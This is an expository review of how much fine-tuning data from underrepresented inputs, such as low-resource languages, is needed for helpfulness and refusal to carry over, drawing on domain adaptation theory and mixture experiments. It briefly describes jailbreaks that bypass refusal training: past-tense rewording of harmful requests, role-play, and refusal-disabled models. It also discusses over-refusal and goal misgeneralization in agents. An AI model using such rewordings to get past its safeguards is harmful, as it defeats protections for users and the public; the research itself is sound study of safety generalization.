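# How much data from an underrepresented kind of input is needed for helpfulness and refusal to carry over to it

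## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Developers turn a large language model into an assistant in two stages. They first train it to predict text from a large and varied collection of writing. They then train it on a far smaller set of examples of how an assistant should help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This smaller set usually covers a narrower range of inputs than the finished model will receive. It may contain mostly short English chats, while users write in Thai or paste a whole book into the conversation. Researchers have asked how far the trained behaviour carries over to such inputs, and how many examples of them the training set needs for it to carry over.

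Much of the interest in this question goes back to InstructGPT, an assistant that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made from OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A classifier labelled around 96% of their roughly 110,000 prompts as English, but they thought the true figure might be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. The rest were in at least 20 other languages, including Spanish and Tibetan. Yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

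The evidence was thin because Ouyang and colleagues picked their prompts to illustrate the effect and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. A year later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, a co-author of the paper, described the same quirk. He would ask in German for a summary and get a perfectly good one in English. He said of the wider effect, "we don't know why", and contrasted it with refusal. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse help with crimes, but users could get that help by having the model play a role. Leike did not think anyone could explain why instruction following had carried over to new settings when refusal had not.

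He also asked the question online, where people disagreed about whether there was anything to explain. One argued that "follow instructions" is the only natural way to extend "follow instructions in English" when the user switches to Chinese, much as an AI that has learned to drive red cars should manage blue ones. In this person's view, nothing more needs explaining if the model already writes competent Chinese. Others replied that people can expect an outcome without knowing how it comes about, as they expected lightning to start fires long before they understood either. Another participant suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes the parts of the network that handle meaning, while language-specific parts still convert text into and out of a form shared across languages. Researchers can test this by looking inside models, but it doesn't explain why the shared parts form at all.

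The extension of a rule that seems natural to a person is a poor guide to what a network will learn. Both sides of Leike's contrast therefore count against the "only natural extension" view. "Answer in English" fitted InstructGPT's training data about as well as "answer in the user's language" did, and the model often answered in English, so more than one extension was available. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get an answer from leading models of the time, even though "decline harmful requests" looks like a rule with one obvious extension.

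### How developers train helpfulness and refusal

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a broad range of text. A pretrained model has learned a lot about languages and subjects, but it continues text and does not reliably do what the user asks, as GPT-3's response to the frog request shows. *Fine-tuning* is all later training.

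*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to produce the desired answers to a set of example requests. For InstructGPT, hired labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.

*Preference training* works from comparisons between answers. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. From these rankings Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a request x. If labellers preferred answer A to answer B, training pushes up the quantity

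σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of how likely a labeller is to prefer A. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model.

Most of the recent work on refusal uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer and needs no separate reward model. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built such pairs for 12 European languages. In every pair the request is harmful, the chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer complies. An "example" can therefore mean a demonstration in one study and a pair of answers in another, so the same number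 of examples may not have the same effect in both.

The usual measure of refusal is the *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is better. Studies measure it differently, so the same rate in two papers may describe very different models. Krasnodębska and colleagues had two safety classifiers label each answer and a third model settle disagreements. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a much harsher test, making up to 20 attempts at each request and counting a success if any attempt worked.

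A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore also track *over-refusal*, which is refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it on 100 harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic. Ouyang and colleagues had already cited this risk in 2022 as a reason for caution about adding refusals. They told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and in most cases InstructGPT followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The original puzzle therefore concerns only helpfulness and offers no evidence that refusal carries over to other languages.

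### Share, count and variety

An *input distribution* is a kind of input, such as Thai chat messages or very long documents, together with how often each input within it occurs. The *source distribution* is the kind that dominates training, and the *target distribution* is the underrepresented kind on which developers want the same behaviour. In much of the research, the target is a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training. The label is relative, since Krasnodębska and colleagues apply it to Polish and Czech, which have far more text online than Swahili.

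The *target share* is the percentage of fine-tuning examples that come from the target distribution. The *target count* is the number of those examples. People easily confuse the two because, within a single experiment, each determines the other.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples, 50 of them in Thai, and finds that it now reliably refuses harmful Thai requests. The developer might report that 5% Thai data is enough or that 50 Thai examples are enough, and both statements are true of that run. For a larger run with 100,000 examples, however, people would have to write 5,000 Thai examples under the 5% rule but still only 50, or 0.05% of the data, under the 50-example rule.

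Either rule could hold, depending on how the English examples affect the model during training. A model learns from small batches. With batches of 32, a 5% share puts one or two Thai examples into a typical batch, whereas at 0.05% only about one batch in sixty contains any. If the English examples in between weaken what the model learned from the Thai ones, perhaps by teaching it to refuse only in English, then the share matters. If they have no effect on it, or teach the same behaviour in a way that carries over to Thai, the Thai examples keep their effect however many English ones surround them, and the count matters. Repetition also complicates the count. Ouyang and colleagues went through their supervised data 16 times, so the model saw each example far more often than the count suggests.

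A small share of InstructGPT's prompts may still have been a thousand or more across the stages of training and testing, since one per cent of 110,000 prompts is 1,100 and four per cent is 4,400. For comparison, *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports clear gains across languages from about 40 non-English examples.

*Variety* is the number of different kinds of input among the examples, and it is separate from count and share. Fifty Thai examples and five examples in each of ten non-English languages have the same count and, in training sets of the same size, the same non-English share. Training on the ten languages might teach the model that the language of a request is irrelevant, which training on the Thai examples might not. Content can vary too. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages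 in English-Centric LLMs? (2025)* compares training on the same mathematical problems in several languages with training on different problems in each, which makes the problems more varied but not the languages.

### Three ways to change the mixture

If n is the number of target examples and m is the number of source examples, the target share is n / (n + m). Changing the share means changing n, m or both, so no study can vary the share alone. Researchers have settled on three designs.

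*Swapping* replaces source examples with target ones while keeping the total fixed. Shaham and colleagues translated 4,640 English requests and answers into 11 languages. They then built training sets in which some percentage of the examples was spread evenly over all 12 languages and the rest was in English, with each example appearing once, in one language. The percentages were 1%, 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. Because the total never changes, extra data cannot explain a gain. But the share and number of target examples rise together, so the design cannot show whether an effect depends on reaching 1% or on reaching 40 examples. Swapping also removes English examples, which may hurt performance in English.

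*Diluting* keeps the target count fixed and adds source data, which lowers the target's share. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 394 past-tense harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed them with increasing numbers of ordinary conversations, so that the refusals made up 30%, 10%, 5% or 2% of the set. The totals run from about 1,300 examples to nearly 20,000. Because every target example was a refusal and the added conversations were there to stop the model refusing too much, lowering the share of past-tense requests also lowered the share of refusals. Pretraining provides a cleaner case. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining (2025)* describes runs that raise English from 22 billion tokens to 134 billion while Arabic stays at about 3.3 billion, so Arabic's share halves from 3.0% to 1.5%.

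*Adding* means keeping the source data unchanged and including target data as well. Krasnodębska and colleagues compare a model trained on 2,889 English pairs with one trained on 34,668 pairs, 2,889 in each of 12 languages. The number of Polish pairs rises from zero to 2,889, and their share rises from zero to about 8%. The total also grows twelvefold and eleven languages are added at once, so an improvement in Polish refusals could come from any of these changes. *English is Not All You Need (2026)* likewise holds the data per language constant while adding languages, and leaves comparisons at a fixed token budget to future work. The mathematics study made a comparison of this kind, between a doubled English set and an equally large set that was half English and half Russian.

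| Design | Target count | Source count | Total | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | rises | falls | fixed | rises |
| Diluting | fixed | rises | rises | falls |
| Adding | rises | fixed | rises | rises |

Researchers would like a *dose-response curve*, which shows the behaviour at several target shares or counts with everything else held fixed. Everything else cannot quite stay fixed, so the most informative experiment would be a grid that varies n and m independently. The grid would show that count matters if performance stayed level wherever n was the same, or that share matters if performance stayed level wherever the ratio of n to m was the same.

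### Zero examples, and what the model already knew

Every such curve starts with no target examples, where share and count are both zero. Researchers call it *zero-shot transfer* when trained behaviour appears on a target distribution that had no fine-tuning examples. Without a measurement at this point, nobody can say what the target examples contributed. If a model already refuses 95% of harmful Thai requests after English-only training, a developer learns very little from finding that it does so after 50 Thai examples. InstructGPT was close to this end of the curve but probably not on it, because its training data included a few prompts in other languages.

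Training with zero target examples can also include data from kinds of input other than the source. Shaham and colleagues trained models on up to six languages, keeping the total number of examples fixed, and tested them on six other languages that appeared only in pretraining. The target count was zero throughout, so any change in performance on those six languages had to come from the choice and variety of the training languages.

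An input type met only in pretraining still counts as zero-shot, because the term refers to the fine-tuning data and not to everything the model has read. GPT-3 could already write fluent French when it gave its useless answer to the French frog request, so fine-tuning only had to teach it what to do with a request. Differences in pretraining can also change the result when the fine-tuning data is similar. Shaham and colleagues found that PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, consistently replied in the user's language after tuning in a single language. They suspected that the multilingual pretraining was the reason, since earlier work on the more English-centred LLaMA models had found otherwise. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots (2023)* reports that one of that family, Llama 2, almost always replied in the language of the request once its tuning data included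 a relatively small number of multilingual conversations. A figure for how many examples are needed therefore applies only to a particular pretrained model, and developers often do not publish which languages their pretraining data contained.

Experiments on refusal also often involve an unknown amount of earlier training, because many start from a model that its developer has already trained to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had already received an unknown amount of safety training from OpenAI before it was trained on the 394 past-tense refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose refusal behaviour other people had deliberately disabled. The smaller of these gave harmful answers to about 75% of harmful English requests, compared with less than 1% for Meta's original. The experiment therefore has a measured starting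 point, but a model that has stopped refusing may still retain much of what it learned about which requests are harmful, so it may need fewer examples than a model learning to refuse for the first time.

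## What domain adaptation theory predicts

Statisticians in the field of *domain adaptation* were studying the choice between share and count before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot. The field deals with learners that train on one distribution and must perform on another, called the target. A standard example is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then sorts a new user's. Researchers prove *bounds*, which are guaranteed limits on how many mistakes such a learner can make on the target. Some of these bounds depend explicitly on the number of target examples.

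Most of the results concern yes-or-no decisions. Refusal fits that format fairly well, since a model either declines a request or answers it, and both harmful answers and over-refusals count as mistakes. Helpfulness fits less well because a request has many good answers.

### Training on source examples alone

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound. The learner picks a classifier h from some set H, such as all classifiers that give each word in a message a weight and add the weights up. For every h in H,

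target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The full theorem has one more term, for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited sample of unlabelled inputs. This term shrinks as the sample grows.

The *source error* is the proportion of source inputs that h gets wrong. Training reduces it directly, and with plenty of source data it can become very small.

The quantity d(S, T) is the *HΔH-divergence* (read "H delta H"). It measures how much the source distribution S and the target distribution T differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

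The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If two users disagree about what counts as spam, no single filter suits both, so λ is large and more source data cannot reduce it.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree at most ½·d more often on the target than on the source, by the definition of the divergence. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

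Suppose a refusal classifier makes mistakes on 2% of English requests, half the divergence between English and Thai is 0.05, and λ is 0.03. Its error on Thai is then at most 10%. If half the divergence were 1 instead, the bound would be 105%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues chose this divergence partly because it can be estimated without labelled target data. To estimate it, they label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ is harder because it depends on the correct answers for target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure λ accurately would have little need to adapt a source classifier. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and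 Ye, 2013) uses a single distance that covers differences in both the inputs and the correct answers, but it also requires correct answers for both source and target inputs.

### Adding target examples

The same paper has a second bound, for a learner with some labelled target examples as well. This learner minimises a weighted average of its two error rates,

α × (error on the target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on the source examples),

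where α is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed dataset gives every example the same weight, which amounts to setting α equal to the target share. A developer who wants a higher α can give target examples extra weight.

With n target examples and m source examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on how far the learner falls short of the best possible target classifier is proportional to

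√VC(H) · √( α²/n + (1 − α)²/m ) + (1 − α)·A.

VC(H) is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For a linear classifier that uses 1,600 word features, it is 1,601. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe A as the total divergence between the two domains. It is the sum of the terms that source training alone cannot remove:

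A = ½·d(S, T) + (the uncertainty in estimating d) + λ.

The first part of the bound is the error from having too few examples, and the second is the error from having the wrong kind. Giving weight to source examples reduces the first error and increases the second.

To see when source data stop being useful, start with all the weight on the target (α = 1) and move a little of it to the source. For each unit of weight moved, the first part of the bound falls by √(VC(H)/n) and the second rises by A. The move is worthwhile only if √(VC(H)/n) is larger than A. Source examples therefore stop helping once

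n ≥ VC(H) / A².

The number of source examples does not appear in this condition. With a VC dimension of 100 and A = 0.1, the threshold is 100/0.01 = 10,000 target examples, whether they make up 1% of a million examples or 50% of 20,000. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the VC dimension is 1,601 and A = 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130. With more target examples than that, they write, it is better to ignore even an infinite amount of source data.

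This threshold is the number of target examples after which source data no longer help, not the number a model needs before a behaviour carries over. It rises as the two distributions become more alike, because a closer source stays useful for longer. Halving A to 0.05, for example, raises the threshold from 10,000 to 40,000. If A were zero, source examples would be as good as target examples and the threshold would be infinite.

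With the omitted constants and logarithms included, the threshold in the 10,000-example case becomes roughly five million. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the threshold changes with VC(H) and A than for predicting its value.

Below the threshold, the best weight is

α* = n/(n + m) · ( 1 + m / √( D²·(n + m) − n·m ) ), where D² = VC(H)/A².

The first factor is the target share. The second is greater than 1 whenever there are source examples and A is above zero, so target examples should get more than their share of the weight. With 1,000 target examples, 99,000 source examples and the threshold still at 10,000, the target share is 1% but α* is about 4.3%, so each target example counts for about four and a half source examples. This lowers the expression above only slightly, from 0.131 with equal weights to 0.129 with the best weights. Target data alone would give 0.316.

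The target share matters more once there are many target examples. With equal weights, the bound simplifies to

√( VC(H)/(n + m) ) + (1 − target share)·A.

Suppose there are now 40,000 target examples. The value is 0.05 if they are used alone, 0.085 if they are pooled with an equal number of source examples, and 0.104 if they make up 1% of a pool of four million. So the threshold is a number of target examples, but pooling all the data with equal weighting adds a penalty that grows as the target share shrinks. A developer could avoid this penalty by choosing α separately.

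Ben-David and colleagues tested these predictions on Amazon reviews, which a linear classifier had to label as positive or negative. Clothing reviews were the target, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. More distant sources gave higher error, and the best α rose with the number of target examples. The α that minimised the bound also gave low error in practice. But the bounds were useless as numerical estimates of error. For books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was above one half, the error rate of random guessing on a balanced test.

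### How much a source example is worth

The divergence compares the source and target over every pair of classifiers in H, including those no sensible learner would choose after seeing the source data. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) ask more narrowly how badly a classifier can do on the target if it does nearly as well as possible on the source.

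Their answer is a number called the *transfer exponent*, ρ. A classifier's *excess error* is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier in H. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error)

for every classifier in H. With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a classifier within 1% of the best on the source is within 1% of the best on the target. With ρ = 2 it may be 10% worse than the best on the target, and with ρ = 3 about 22% worse.

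The exponent also determines how many target examples the source data can replace. If labels are equally noisy in the source and target and the same classifier is best for both, m source examples are about as useful as m^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source examples can then replace about a million target examples when ρ = 1, a thousand when ρ = 2, and a hundred when ρ = 3. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes this as a continuum from easy to hard transfer and criticises the older divergences as pessimistic.

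An example from Hanneke and Kpotufe shows how pessimistic bounds that add a divergence can be. The inputs are numbers, and the correct label changes at ½. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target inputs from 0 to 1. A learner that puts the change at 0.6 misclassifies 5% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. Putting it at any other wrong point between 0 and 1 also makes the target error exactly twice the source error, so ρ = 1, and target error falls towards zero as source data accumulate. But a divergence of the older kind is ¼ here, so a bound that adds it stays at or above 25%, however many source examples the learner has.

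The exponent can also differ by direction, because training on S may prepare a learner for T better than training on T prepares it for S. No symmetric distance can capture this. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe cases with ρ below 1, where a source example is more useful than a target example. This can happen when the source is cleaner, as when a learner trains on controlled laboratory data to prepare for noisy real-world data.

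They also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can do better by more than a constant factor than one that uses only the more informative of the two datasets. Target data start to determine the result once n passes m^(1/ρ). For ρ = 2, that means 1,000 target examples alongside a million source examples, or 100 alongside 10,000. As the source data grow, the number of target examples needed rises but their share of the data falls, so neither the "5% is enough" rule nor the "50 examples are enough" rule from the earlier Thai example would hold in general.

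### Critical target sizes

*On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) studies a case in which combining source and target data does better than using either alone. The learner estimates an unknown curve from noisy points. The curve is the same for source and target, and only the positions of the points differ. Target points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Source points have density a·x^(a−1), so for large a they cluster near 1 and leave the region near 0 almost empty. The parameter β describes how smooth the curve is.

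With a = 4, a tenth of the target points lie below 0.1, but only one source point in 10,000 does. Of a million source points, only about 100 would fall there. Most of the learner's error comes from that region, so additional target points can help there.

For β = 1 and a = 4, Zhou and Yang's formulas give three critical sizes for the target data, given m source examples. Target data begin to matter at about m^0.5 examples. At about m^0.75, target data alone do as well as source data alone. At about m, the source data stop improving the rate of learning. The numbers below ignore constants and show the target share in brackets.

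| Source examples | Target data begin to matter | Target data match the source | Source stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 31,600 (3.1%) | 1,000,000 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 1,000 (9.1%) | 10,000 (50%) |

The first figure for a million source examples is a thousand target points because about 100 of those fall below 0.1, as many as from the million source points. Fewer target points would add little to the learner's information about the sparse region.

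With 10,000 source examples, the learner needs about 100 target examples before they matter. That is a tenth as many as with the large dataset, but ten times the share (1% instead of 0.1%). Using the large dataset's share would therefore add only about ten target examples, which is too few, while using its count would add 1,000, which is more than necessary.

Between the first and last of these sizes, combining the two datasets gives a lower error than using either alone. Target points fill in the sparse region, while the far more numerous source points determine the rest of the curve. The benefit is greatest when the two datasets would give the same error on their own. With a million source examples and 31,600 target examples, the combined error is about a third of what either would give alone, again ignoring constants. With 10,000 source examples and 1,000 target examples, it is a little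 under half.

This is consistent with Hanneke and Kpotufe's result that a learner may as well use only the better dataset. Their guarantee has to hold for the worst pair of distributions with a given exponent, whereas Zhou and Yang analyse one specific pair. Zhou and Yang also ran simulations with up to 100,000 source points, and the benefit grew with the amount of data at close to the predicted rate.

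The exact exponents should not be applied to language, because they come from a curve with a single input and change with β and a. The number of target examples needed to improve the rate rises as the curve gets smoother and falls as the source gets sparser. If a is at most 2 + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 for β = 1, the source covers the low end well enough that a target sample smaller than the source sample never improves the rate.

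### When a modest target sample does not help

All the results so far assume some relationship between source and target, whether a small divergence, a finite exponent or a shared curve. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is a diagnostic tool that hospitals with plenty of data develop for rural populations with very little data.

The learner draws examples from k source hospitals and rules out every classifier whose error is too high at any of them. Its error on the target can exceed that of the worst remaining classifier there by at most ε. The standard is no stricter because, without any link between the hospitals and the target, the source data give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier to another. The number of source examples the learner needs is proportional to k times the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

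Dwork and colleagues then give the learner labelled examples from the target. In the worst case, the number of source examples it needs stays essentially the same until the target sample reaches about

( VC(H) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With that many target examples, the learner could ignore the hospitals altogether. For a VC dimension of 100 and ε = 0.1, this is again about 10,000. The formula resembles the earlier threshold, but ε is the accuracy that someone asks for and A is a property of the two distributions. If the surviving classifiers make no mistakes on the target, ε replaces ε² and the figure drops to about 1,000.

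The proof uses a large collection of candidate rules. One is accurate at every hospital, and each of the others has too high an error at exactly one. To find the accurate rule, the learner needs enough data from every hospital to identify the rules that fail there. A small target sample doesn't eliminate enough candidates to remove this requirement.

The theorem shows that such unfavourable cases exist, but they may be rare. Two human languages can express the same requests, so they have far more in common than distributions that an adversary picks. Still, the theorem rules out any small number of target examples that would be enough for every possible source and target. If 50 Thai examples are enough to teach a model to refuse in Thai, the reason must be how Thai and English are related or what the model already knows.

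### How well the theory fits language models

The HΔH bound can become vacuous when the target is another language. Thai and English use different scripts, so a simple program can tell them apart. If H contains one classifier that refuses every request and another that refuses every request except those in Thai, the two disagree on all Thai inputs and no English ones. The divergence is then 2, and the cap on Thai error is at least 100%, which any classifier satisfies. A neural network can easily represent both classifiers.

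Adding more training languages does not help much. Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to several sources and show that a mixture can be closer to the target than any single source. But on raw text, the same pair of classifiers separates Thai from any mixture of languages that does not include it, so the divergence stays at 2.

More flexible models weaken the theory's guarantees in two ways. First, they can increase the divergence between domains, even when the data stay the same. Redko and colleagues show this with two overlapping clouds of points that a nonlinear classifier can separate fairly well but a linear one cannot, which makes the divergence much larger for the nonlinear class. Second, VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights in a network, and large language models have billions. A guarantee from target data alone needs many more examples than the VC dimension,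 yet Shaham and colleagues saw gains from about 40 examples.

The transfer exponent avoids some of these problems. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which source and target inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre but different sizes, so they never overlap. If H contains only flat boundaries through the centre, a rule learned on one sphere works equally well on the other, because only the direction of an input matters. A rule can therefore transfer between two kinds of input even when they can be told apart.

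But a network can learn to treat the two spheres differently, just as it can learn to refuse only in English. An English-only refusal rule makes no mistakes on the English data but many on Thai. If H contains this rule, no finite ρ satisfies the definition, and no number of English examples guarantees anything about Thai. Whether refusal transfers zero-shot then depends on which of the rules that fit the English data training finds. These bounds don't predict which one, because they hold for every rule in H and don't account for what the model learned about Thai in pretraining.

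A defender of the theory can reply that the divergence should be measured on a representation of the text, not on the raw text. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already argued in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that a good representation of the inputs is crucial for adaptation. In a language model, the natural choice is the list of numbers that the network computes internally for each request. If the model's languages share internal representations, a Thai request and its English translation would produce similar numbers, and a simple classifier using those numbers may find little difference between the Thai and English distributions. The VC dimension would also be that of the simple classifier, not the whole network.

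This reply is reasonable, but it needs conditions. The representation has to keep the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or λ will rise as the divergence falls. Redko and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that bringing the two samples closer is not enough when no classifier does well on both. The model also has to track which language it is reading to answer in it. If a simple classifier can identify the language from the same representation, the divergence is large again, even if refusal does not depend on it. Finally, fine-tuning changes the representation, so a measurement taken beforehand may not describe the finished model.

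Pretraining may also help by leaving only a few plausible rules for fine-tuning to choose between. The number of target examples necessary to pick out one rule from a finite list grows with the logarithm of the list's length. When one rule makes no mistakes on the target, it is roughly

( log(number of rules) + log(1/δ) ) / ε.

For a thousand candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 100 examples. For just two rules, such as "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English", it gives about 37. These lists are invented for illustration, and real networks do not have an explicit list of candidate rules. Still, the calculation shows that needing only tens of target examples is compatible with learning theory if pretraining has already ruled out most of the candidates.

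Another limitation is that all of these bounds are caps on error. A model can do far better than its cap, so a bound of 100% error on Thai does not predict that the model will fail there. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) forecasts the error itself for a very simple model. A *perceptron* computes its output from a weighted sum of p input numbers. The source and target tasks each have a hidden set of correct weights, and the similarity between the tasks ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The learner trains on the source, copies some of the resulting weights, and fits the rest to the target data.

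For this model they can calculate the target error exactly in the limit of very many inputs, and the calculation closely matched simulations with 2,500 of them. When the learner minimises squared error with no added penalty, copying helps only if the similarity is above

1 − K·( 1/(n/p − 1) − 1/(m/p − 1) ),

where K is about 0.285 for yes-or-no labels and both n and m are larger than p. With 2p target examples and 4p source examples, the similarity has to be above about 0.81. Doubling both raises this to about 0.95, although the target share is one third in each case. When target examples outnumber source examples, the required similarity is above 1, so copying never helps.

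Dhifallah and Lu also tried a method closer to fine-tuning, in which the learner may change every weight but is penalized for moving away from the source solution. In their simulations, it usually did better than copying. Their forecasts depend on the inputs being random numbers from a bell curve and the model having a single layer. A language model learns its own features from text over many layers, and the formula has no term for them.

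## Mixture experiments in classifiers, game agents and pretraining

Researchers have varied the number of minority examples and their share of the training data most freely in systems that are practical to train many times, such as image classifiers and game-playing agents. Some of these experiments suggest that the number matters, and others suggest that the share does. The differences between the experiments help in judging what to expect from a chat assistant.

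### Group size and group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a classifier's error on one group of inputs. With n examples from that group (the target) and m from all the others, it is

target error ≈ a/n^p + b/(n + m)^q + c.

The first term is the error that only more examples from the target group can reduce, and the second is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms shrink as data is added. For instance, if p is ½, quadrupling the number of target examples halves the first term.

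The target share does not appear in the formula. Adding source examples while n stays fixed can only lower the predicted error or leave it unchanged. Share becomes important when the total is fixed, because every target example then replaces a source example. Rolf and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest average error across all the people or inputs that the classifier will serve. A group's best share of the training set is proportional to

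(its share of the population × a)^(1/(p+1)).

Suppose that 10% of the population belongs to group A, and that a = 3 and p = ½ for both groups, with the other terms negligible. These values are close to the ones that Rolf and colleagues fitted to photographs of animals and vehicles. Group A's weight is then 0.1^(2/3) = 0.215 and the other group's is 0.9^(2/3) = 0.932, so A should get about 19% of the training set, or roughly 1,880 examples out of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The error on A falls from 9.5% to 6.9%, while the other group's rises from 3.2% to 3.3%. The average error falls only from 3.8% to 3.7%, so a developer who tracked only the average would barely notice the change.

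In experiments with a fixed total, average error on the photographs rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the training set. The same happened on images of skin lesions when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Because the total was fixed, the number of animal photographs changed along with their share, so the threshold for animals could equally be a count of 1,000.

Rolf and colleagues then varied group size and total size separately, which comes close to the experiment needed to distinguish the effect of a group's share of the data from the effect of its count. For the photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own count. For book reviews, where the classifier predicted a reader's rating, the total mattered much more. By their fitted values, ten times as many reviews of history books would cut the part of the error that depends on the group's count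 by about 16%, while ten times as many reviews overall would cut the part that depends on the total by about 57%.

The fitted values are too uncertain for planning a large dataset. In one test, Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews and used each to recommend a split for 40,000 new ones. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that the split between groups can be crucial or irrelevant, depending on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation.

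### Source data that helps at first and then hurts

The formula assumes that extra source data never does harm, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their own skin-lesion data. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. When they left that study out, the classifier's score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

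De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that the same kind of source data can help in small amounts and hurt in large ones. In their simplest example, a learner places a cut-off between two overlapping groups of numbers. Both groups lie 1.6 units higher in the source data than in the target data. With 100 target examples, the error was lowest when they added 28 source examples.

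Extra examples reduce the random error in the cut-off, but these also shift it in the wrong direction. The average shift is 1.6·m/(n + m), and the typical random error is proportional to 1/√(n + m). The table shows both for 100 target examples and a spread of 10 within each group, and the last column gives the sum of their squares.

| Source examples | Average shift | Typical random error | Mean squared error |
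|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 1.94 |

De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that learned to tell birds from cats, with upright pictures as the target and rotated ones as the source. Slightly rotated pictures always helped. A few pictures rotated by 60° or 135° also helped, but twenty for every upright picture gave a higher error than a smaller number did. Adding pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, steadily improved performance on the similar CIFAR-10 collection, so the pattern isn't universal.

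In this diluting design, error eventually rose as the target share fell, so keeping the number of target examples fixed did not protect performance. The effect weakened or vanished with more target examples. Pretraining on 14,000 pictures of birds and cats lowered error overall, but error still rose as source data accumulated. Ben-David and colleagues' bound for pooled data did not predict the initial dip in the number example.

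De Silva and colleagues removed the harm by giving target examples more weight, after searching for the best weight. Filling half or three quarters of each training batch with target examples also lowered the error. Both methods require knowing which examples belong to the target, which is often impossible with scraped images but easy when the target is text in Thai.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

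A model can also learn the wrong rule when its source data fits more than one. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, much as "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" fit English data equally well.

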